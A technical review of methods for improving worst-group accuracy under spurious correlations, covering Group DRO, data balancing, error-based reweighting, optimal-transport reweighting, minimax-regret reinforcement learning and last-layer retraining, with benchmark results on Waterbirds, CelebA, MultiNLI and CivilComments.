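On CelebA they trained a small residual network at increasing widths. The narrowest version misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. As the network widened, its training error fell to zero and its average test error improved, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds they varied the size of a simpler model, a linear classifier on random combinations of features from a fixed network. Its worst-group error was 26.6% at the best size, but at least 42.4% at every size large enough to fit all the training data.

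Removing images at random from the larger groups until every group was as small as the smallest reversed the trend, and larger networks did better both on average and on the worst group. This left 3.4% of CelebA and under 5% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, ten percentage points lower than the best weighted network, and about the same average error.

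They argue that this happens because training favours solutions that memorise few examples. They analysed a linear classifier whose inputs contain a core feature, a spurious feature and a very large number of noise features. The noise in one training example is nearly unrelated to the noise in any other, so the classifier can memorise an example by using its noise to correct the answer on that example without affecting its answers on others.

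Every memorised example makes the classifier's parameters larger. Whatever the example weights, training approaches the max-margin solution in the long run, and this solution has the smallest parameters that give every training example a margin of at least one. It therefore tends to memorise little.

Suppose a network can classify the background correctly in every Waterbirds image but misclassifies the bird in 10% of them. It has to memorise the 240 bias-conflicting images if it relies on the background, and about 480 images if it relies on the bird. Relying on the background requires less memorisation, and example weights do not help because they leave both counts the same.

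Subsampling leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 in all. The background is now misleading in 112 of them, while the bird is misread in about 22, so relying on the bird produces far fewer errors than relying on the background.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for extreme imbalance, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Without noise features, which let a model memorise examples, the weighted classifier's error can stay below a quarter. The theorem does not directly cover Waterbirds, which has only 19 majority images for every minority image. But in simulations with a ratio of nine to one, larger models still did worse on the minority groups. This harm disappeared when the groups were equal in size or the spurious feature carried no information.

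The argument assumes that the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this may not hold, and that a model might use the spurious feature instead of a reliable core feature because the core feature is more complex to compute.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to equalise group sizes can lower a max-margin classifier's worst-group error when the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A max-margin boundary depends on extreme examples, and a large group contains more of them than a small one.

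### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared Group DRO with four ways of balancing the data. They equalised either the classes or the groups, either by discarding examples once before training or by sampling the rarer ones more often. Balancing classes requires no group labels in training.

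The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of identities such as religion or gender are the spurious feature. Each method was run five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
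|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal classes, discarding | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Equal classes, sampling | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Equal groups, discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Equal groups, sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

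Group DRO's lead of 1.7 points over discarding examples comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, discarding examples until the groups were equal averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for Group DRO. Discarding also took 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for Group DRO.

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too strong a remedy for MultiNLI. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network can't rely on them for most of the data and has to learn other features anyway. Equalising the groups leaves about 4% of the examples, and the loss of data cancels the benefit.

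ERM scored 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 60.0% under standard training and 63.7% after tuning in the 2019 experiments. Idrissi and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation images. With that much tuning, Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrank to 1.6 points.

The methods differed in how much they relied on regularisation. With only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for equal sampling of groups and 10.3 for Group DRO, but only 1.5 for discarding examples. This fits the theory for linear models, in which discarding examples can move the max-margin boundary but reweighting them cannot. Early stopping also makes equal sampling more like discarding, because a short run repeats the rare examples many times but uses only some of the common ones.

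All these scores depended on using group labels in the validation set to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Which shifts balancing can correct

Those four data sets all contain strong imbalances between groups. The *Change is Hard* benchmark of Yang and colleagues covers a wider range, with 20 training methods and 12 data sets sorted by their main type of shift. In their main comparison, no method had group labels for training or validation, so Group DRO and the balancing methods used classes instead.

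The methods consistently beat ERM on data with spurious correlations or class imbalance. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with unbalanced classes, Group DRO over classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. They improved little on ERM under attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare in training regardless of the label. On MultiNLI, which Yang and colleagues place in this category, Group DRO over classes scored 64.1%, below ERM's 66.4%. Like the balancing schemes, the methods brought no overall gain when the test data contained attributes absent from training.

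To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained the feature-extraction layers separately from the final classifier and balanced the data for one or the other. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Main type of shift | Balanced feature layers | Balanced final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
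| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the features that ERM learns seem good enough, and the problem is how the final classifier combines them. Under attribute imbalance, the features could be better, although balancing improved them only slightly.

The benchmark also softens Idrissi and colleagues' conclusion about model selection. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, gave results less than two points worse on average than using group labels in validation. Across six data sets, stopping training at the highest overall accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points relative to the best possible stopping point, while stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy reduced it by 1.8 points. On CelebA, the latter reduction was 5.0 points.

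Worst-class accuracy has an unusual advantage on Waterbirds because the backgrounds in the validation set are evenly split, so accuracy on waterbirds gives equal weight to the two waterbird groups. With a more typical, skewed validation set, a network that relied on the background could achieve high worst-class accuracy.

Group labels in training still made a large difference to methods designed to use them. Without them, Group DRO reached only 73.1% on Waterbirds.

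### Class imbalance and long training

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) later looked more closely at balancing classes, the option left when group labels are missing. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, they fine-tuned pretrained networks until the networks nearly fitted their training data, using standard settings instead of an extensive search. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 in Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 in CelebA and 7.9 to 1 in CivilComments.

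On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the smaller class more often raised worst-group accuracy at first, but that accuracy collapsed as training continued and ended no higher than without balancing. Weighting the smaller class in the loss had the same effect. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfit the smallest group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA, because training repeats that group's examples or gives them more weight. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

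The effect of discarding examples from the larger class depended on which class the small groups belonged to. All 1,387 blond men in CelebA belong to the smaller class, so none are discarded and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the 184 landbirds on water belong to the larger class. Reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of those 184, and worst-group accuracy fell.

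Idrissi and colleagues advised against discarding examples to balance the classes, the weakest method in their comparison. But LaBonte and colleagues found it the best class-balancing method on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. The rankings probably differ because Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to tune every method and stop it at its best epoch, which protects sampling from the collapse.

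LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise called mixture balancing. It discards part of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 2 to 1, and then samples from the remaining data so that the classes appear equally often. It was the best class-balancing method on Waterbirds, at 81.1%, and on CivilComments, at 77.6%. Choosing the ratio by worst-class accuracy gave the same ratios as choosing it with group labels.

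In *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, a Georgia Tech master's thesis that draws on this work, Zhang (2025) reports that balancing the groups themselves does not prevent the collapse. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training for a ResNet-50 on CelebA and BERT on CivilComments, whether the groups were balanced by sampling or by weighting. Weighting also led to a collapse on MultiNLI. Early stopping, strong regularisation or discarding data is therefore still needed even when the groups are known.

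The newer experiments also qualify the 2020 result on model size. Zhang reports that with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network, rose from 69.2% with 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% with 88 million. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks generally did better when the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with a poorly chosen method, size made no difference or hurt performance. This agrees with the 2020 experiments, in which size hurt performance when the groups were balanced by weighting but helped when they were balanced by discarding data.

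LaBonte and colleagues found that, even after class balancing, groups differed in how widely their features spread in the network's last hidden layer. Within each class, the smaller group almost always had the greater maximum spread, and the class with the larger imbalance in spread usually had the larger accuracy gap between its groups. A wide spread could make a group harder to separate with a single boundary, but the measurements show only that imbalances in spread and accuracy gaps are correlated.

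In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) extend the question to text from several sources, where the link between a document's source and its label changes after training. For example, a hospital may first supply notes chosen because they mention drug abuse and later supply ordinary notes. A model that recognises the hospital's style will then overestimate drug abuse in the later notes. Their software creates test sets with increasing amounts of this shift, which is a harder check than a single balanced test set. They compared 19 methods, including Group DRO, and found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. Like Group DRO, this method requires knowing each training example's group, which here is its source.

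## Weighting without group labels: learning from a model's errors

Without group labels, a method needs another signal to decide which examples should get more weight. Most signals researchers have tried come from a model's errors, since a model that relies on a shortcut does badly on bias-conflicting examples.

### Relative difficulty

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began *Learning from Failure* by asking when a shortcut harms a network. They used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears in its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, the same correlation did almost no harm, and the network scored 99.97%.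 They concluded that a correlation harms a network only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature.

They also found that harmful shortcuts affect the order of learning. The loss on images that fitted the pattern quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell later. A high loss early in training is therefore a clue that an example is bias-conflicting.

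Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side, one biased and one debiased. The biased network uses the generalised cross-entropy loss

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. The gradient of the new loss is p^q times the ordinary gradient. With q = 0.7, the value Nam and colleagues used, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient and an example with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Training therefore favours the examples that the network already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

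The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy with the example weight

w = L_B / (L_B + L_D)

where L_B and L_D are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks on that example. The table works this out for two Waterbirds images with made-up probabilities.

| Example | p, biased network | p, debiased network | L_B | L_D | Example weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
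| Waterbird on land | 0.05 | 0.40 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The waterbird on land counts about six times as much as the waterbird on water. An image that is equally hard for both networks gets a weight of 0.5.

When 99.5% of the Colored MNIST training images followed the pattern, the method raised accuracy on the unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which had the colour labels, reached 59.7%. On CelebA, accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to Group DRO's 83.4%.

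The gain depended on making the biased network more biased than ordinary training would. When Nam and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on Colored MNIST with 99% biased images fell from 74.0% with the full method to 49.9%. An ordinary network also partly learns the digits, so its losses separate biased images from the rest less well.

One of Nam and colleagues' tests came closer to measuring transfer. They collected photographs of six actions, each in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or pole vaulting against the sky. The test photographs showed the same actions in other places, and the method raised accuracy on them from 51.9% to 63.0%. The training set deliberately had no such combinations, although the method assumes that some bias-conflicting examples exist. Nam and colleagues suggest that the method helped by making the network learn from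 harder images.

The method also assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, object that nothing guarantees this. They instead look for the epoch at which the misclassified examples lie, on average, farthest from the region of their correct class in the network's feature space, and use the errors from that epoch.

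### Misclassified examples

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced the interacting networks with two ordinary training runs. They first train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set. They then train a new network on

λ × (sum of losses over the error set) + (sum of losses over all other examples)

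where λ is the example weight for the errors. In practice, each example in the error set appears λ times per epoch. The initial run has to stop early, because a network that fits all its training data has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when this run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data. Only Group DRO used group labels in training.

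| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, where Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each data set.

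The error set only roughly identifies the groups. On Waterbirds it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. More than half of the set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance.

Removing those extra waterbirds from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues swapped every image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by roughly rebalancing groups and classes, and it matters little which members of a group get the extra weight.

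Keeping the error set fixed also matters. When Liu and colleagues recomputed it every 10 epochs while training the final network, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 epochs. A related method that concentrates on the examples with the highest current loss reached 75.9%. The share of waterbirds on land among its selected examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, probably because giving an example extra weight lowers its loss, which removes it from the selection.

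All these results relied on group labels in the validation set. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, and that of Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. Both methods did worse than ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy, so on these data sets the group labels used for tuning mattered more than the weighting method.

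A small number of such labels may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but 76.0% with a twentieth.

### Wrong labels and transport cost

A high loss can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random. About 350 landbirds on land would be labeled "waterbird", along with the roughly 50 waterbirds on land that keep their correct label. A network that relies on the background would classify all 400 as landbirds, so all 400 would count as errors. Upweighting them would mostly train the final network to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

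The ratio in Learning from Failure gives limited protection against mislabelled images. Such an image should be hard for both networks, so its weight should be near 0.5, at least until the debiased network memorises it. That is still four times the weight of the easy waterbird in the example above.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, corrupted 10% of the training labels in CelebA and measured how much weight the corrupted examples received. Two rules that favour the highest-loss examples gave them about twice their proportional share. A method that learned its weights, with a penalty on concentrating them, gave the corrupted examples almost exactly their share. The learned weights avoid the excess but do not separate informative hard examples from corrupted ones, which Wang and colleagues leave to future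 work.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does not use losses. Its method, POTER, compares the training images with a small reference set that has group labels. For Waterbirds, this set is the 599 validation images from the two bias-conflicting groups.

The comparison uses optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, like moving piles of earth into a set of holes. Each training image is a pile and each reference image a hole. The cost of moving mass from training image i to reference image j is

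C_ij = squared distance between their features, if the labels match

C_ij = infinity, if the labels differ

The features come from a network trained on a large general collection of photographs, with no further training on Waterbirds. The infinite cost keeps all the mass within its class. Without it, mass could move at low cost from a waterbird on water to a reference landbird on water, because the backgrounds are alike. The method would then treat an overrepresented image as a good match for the reference set.

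The solution gives each training image a number f_i, its dual potential, which measures how quickly the total cost would rise if that image had more mass. It is high for images that are far from the reference set or in an overcrowded region. The example weight is

w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / (the sum of exp(−f_j/τ) over all training images j)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1, an image with a potential of 0.5 gets 7.4 times the weight of an image with a potential of 2.5. Of all possible weights, these minimise the weighted average of the potentials plus τ times a penalty for departing from equal weights. POTER then gives each class the same total weight, caps the largest weights and trains a single network.

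On Waterbirds, POTER's average weights were 0.31 for landbirds on land, 6.32 for landbirds on water, 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 1.87 for waterbirds on water. These are fairly close to the importance weights for an equal mix of the groups, although POTER had no group labels in the training set. The main difference is for waterbirds on land, whose average weight was about half their importance weight of 21.4.

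A landbird on land mislabeled as "waterbird" can only move to the reference waterbirds on land. It shares their background, but the pretrained features place it far from them, so it gets a low weight. This requires features that can already partly tell landbirds from waterbirds.

Distance alone is a less effective basis for the weights than optimal transport. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on each image's distance to its nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER. Many training images can be close to the same few reference images, but optimal transport limits how much weight can be matched to each reference image.

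The table gives worst-group accuracy with the original training labels and with 10% or 30% of them randomly flipped. Jo and colleagues took the figures for Just Train Twice and END from an earlier study. END gives more weight to examples on which a model is uncertain, and KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours.

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, original | CelebA, 10% | CelebA, 30% |
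|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 80.0% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 87.6% | 78.2% |

Just Train Twice's performance collapsed, and Group DRO's also dropped even though it used group labels in training. POTER did best or nearly best throughout, although its lead over END on CelebA shrank from 7.8 points to 0.4 as the noise increased. On CivilComments with 30% noise, POTER reached 63.1%, about the same as KNN-RAD and a loss-based method. Jo and colleagues explain that the main imbalance in CivilComments is between toxic and non-toxic comments, which class balancing can correct.

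The methods differed more when Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, while KNN-RAD fell to 7.5% and 63.7%. On Waterbirds, only about 144 labels were wrong, compared with about 480 in the test with 10% uniform noise. But most labels in the minority groups were wrong, so KNN-RAD could no longer use an image's neighbours to correct its label.

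POTER depends on its reference set, though the set can be small or imperfect. It reached 89.8% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the reference images (about 60), although the full validation set was still available for choosing settings. With 30% of the reference labels flipped, it reached 82.5%. It reached 89.3% without group labels in validation, probably helped by the balanced backgrounds of the validation images. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the reference set.

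For noise in the minority groups, they also used only bias-conflicting images as the reference set, but for uniform noise they used equal numbers of bias-conflicting and other images in each class. Someone who does not know which kind of noise the labels have would have to choose between these sets by validation. The reference images came from the same balanced source as the test images, so none of these results show transfer.

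### Regret in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labels, can also learn a shortcut. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always ran to the corner earned nearly as much reward as one that looked for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned this shortcut still runs skilfully to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains capable but pursues a proxy for the intended goal.

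Each maze is a level, and the levels with the cheese away from the corner play the part of bias-conflicting examples. To find them, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret:

regret on a level = the best return any agent could get there − the return this agent gets

The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. An adversary, a second procedure that works against the agent, picks the levels with the highest regret for the agent to train on.

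Unlike loss, regret measures only the shortfall an agent could have avoided. If walls block the mouse from reaching the cheese, the return is zero, but so is the regret, because no agent could do better. An adversary that looked for low returns would waste training on such mazes, much as Just Train Twice wastes weight on mislabelled photographs.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training for the highest average return allows goal misgeneralisation. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the cheese from the corner, a mouse that fails only on those levels loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce this mouse.

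Minimax-regret training instead looks for the agent with the lowest regret when the adversary chooses the levels that maximize it. Because the agent in this analysis sees the whole level, a single agent can in principle act optimally on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could choose. This includes the mix in deployment, so the agent's return there is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes an ideal adversary that can choose any level, and a reward that is correct on the rare levels.

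Real adversaries are more limited. One stored the sampled levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them. A more advanced one also randomly edited these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both with domain randomisation, the standard method, which samples levels from a fixed distribution. They tested every agent on levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy.

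When 1% of training levels had the cheese away from the corner, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went for the cheese. Domain randomisation needed about 10%. The adversaries usually picked these levels far more often than chance, which had much the same effect as giving them more weight.

The regret-based methods failed when such levels were too rare for the adversary to find. The adversary could repeat such a level only if training had sampled one or its edits could create one. Importance weighting has the same limitation when the training data lack part of the target distribution.

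They also failed when the estimate of regret was poor. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the practical estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. In a harder game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key worked well. The test levels had many keys and few chests. The agent rarely got high returns on levels like these by chance, so the estimates were too low and the adversary overlooked them. The more advanced adversary then did worse than domain randomisation. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave it the true best return, computed by solving each level, it avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three of their games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

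### Why the training data are not enough

Different causes can produce the same training data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with a label and two features, each either 0 or 1, where the features could be the shape and colour of a digit. Half the training data come from one environment, or source, and half from another, with no record of which example came from which.

In one version of the world, the shape determines the label, apart from some noise, and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the alternative version, the colour determines the label and agrees with it 85% of the time in both environments, while the shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once the environments are mixed, both versions give the same proportions:

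| Features that agree with the label | Share of training data |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

No method that sees only these examples and their labels can tell which feature will stay reliable. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any such mixture containing spurious features, one can construct another causal process that gives the same distribution but has different stable features.

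They tested several methods on images of coloured digits built in both ways. In the test images, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, environments known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

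Environment inference uses an ERM model to assign examples to environments. Like Learning from Failure, it treats whatever the initial model relies on as the shortcut. Both methods did better than ERM when colour was the shortcut and worse when colour was the stable feature. Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It did well in both cases, but only because it was given each example's environment.

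Every method therefore relies on some information beyond the training examples and their labels, even if that reliance is unstated. Learning from Failure assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Just Train Twice and POTER use validation data, and minimax-regret training uses a reward that stays correct on the rare levels. Lin and colleagues suggest using facts that people often record, such as when or where each example was collected. Their method uses only those facts to divide the examples into environments, choosing the division that makes unstable features easiest to expose. It can work only if the recorded facts are related to what makes the shortcut vary.

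## Reweighting only the last layer: deep feature reweighting

Many of the methods above use group labels in the validation set only to choose settings. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses those labelled examples to refit the last layer of a network already trained by ERM. They claim that a network usually learns the core feature well even when its predictions rely on the shortcut. If so, the problem is how the last layer combines the features, and a few hundred examples may be enough to correct it.

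### The procedure

Everything before the last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers φ_1(x), ..., φ_d(x), its features. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. For two classes, the last layer computes

f(x) = b + Σ a_k × φ_k(x)

and the sign of f(x) gives the answer. The network weights a_k determine how much each feature counts. On Waterbirds, DFR works as follows.

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set, without group labels.
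2. Freeze every layer except the last and compute the features of the validation images.
3. Keep every validation image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. The smallest groups have 133 images, so this gives 532 in all.
4. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression. An L1 penalty, λ × Σ |a_k|, sets many of the network weights to exactly zero.
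5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting network weights.

Every image in the balanced set has the same example weight, so the "reweighting" in the method's name refers to network weights. The penalty strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half.

The penalty matters because there are almost four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging also helped on CelebA, where a single fit reached about 85% and the average of three fits reached 88.6%.

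### Do the features contain the bird?

To test the claim behind the method, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
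| Bird matches background in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Bird matches background in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Bird matches background in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the other networks when the background was removed. Results were similar in the reverse task, where the background was the label and the bird was the shortcut. The networks relied on the bird but still learned the background.

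These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so they did not have to learn about birds from Waterbirds alone. DFR reached 88.7% on Waterbirds using ImageNet features and training only the last layer, but only 53.9% without ImageNet training. Results on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, depended less on ImageNet. DFR reached 85.0% there without ImageNet training and 73.1% with ImageNet features alone.

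A second test used small networks without pretraining. The top half of each image showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Fitting a new last layer on balanced images still recovered high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

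A network can reach high accuracy after refitting without having learned the core feature during training, because generic features can be useful too. To test for this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks only to tell 0 from 1, then refitted their last layers to classify the bottom halves. These control networks reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. When the correlation in training was perfect, the original networks clearly beat the controls only on digits, where they reached about 99%. When it was 95% or 99%, they beat the controls on all three. The claim that the original networks learned the core feature is therefore well supported when training includes at least a few bias-conflicting examples, and less so when it includes none.

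### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy for three versions of DFR. The first refits the last layer on a balanced part of the training data. The second does the same, but keeps the minority groups out of the first stage of training. The third is the standard version, which uses validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
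| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| DFR, training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| DFR, minority groups kept for the last layer | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| DFR, validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Standard DFR roughly matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs group labels only for the validation set. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

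The gap between the first two versions on CelebA suggests that the last layer needs to be retrained on minority examples the network has not fitted. A network that has memorised its few blond men probably gives them features that are easier to classify than those of new blond men.

Retraining more of the network did not help. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. DFR also worked when the original network was poor. One ERM network with stronger weight decay scored only 24.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, and a new last layer raised this to 88.0%. These results agree with *Change is Hard*, where only balancing the final classifier helped against spurious correlations.

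### Background and texture in ImageNet models

The ImageNet experiments come closer to testing transfer. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted new last layers for nine broad object classes. A last layer fitted on ordinary photographs scored 92% on objects against a black background but 86% on objects pasted onto random backgrounds from other photographs.

Fitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved both scores. It also improved accuracy on objects pasted over paintings, a kind of background not used in the fit. When the fit included ordinary photographs, accuracy on them barely fell. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the objects, the gain was small and appeared only with all 45,000 images, because backgrounds are not the main difference between renditions and photographs.

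Networks trained on ImageNet also tend to classify images by texture, whereas people tend to use shape. On images in which the two conflict, the original network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on stylised images, in which style transfer had replaced the original textures, raised this share to 34.0% but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on ordinary and stylised images together was a better compromise, as it raised the share to 30.6% and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell only to 74.5%.

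A network trained on stylised images from the start classified by shape in 81.4% of cases. A new last layer can only use the shape information that earlier layers provide, which was a serious limit here.

### Fewer group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how many group labels DFR needs. They refitted the last layer on half of the validation set in several ways, and the table gives the worst-group accuracies. For CivilComments they merged all mentions of identity into one feature, so those scores are not comparable with the ones above.

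| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with equal classes, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
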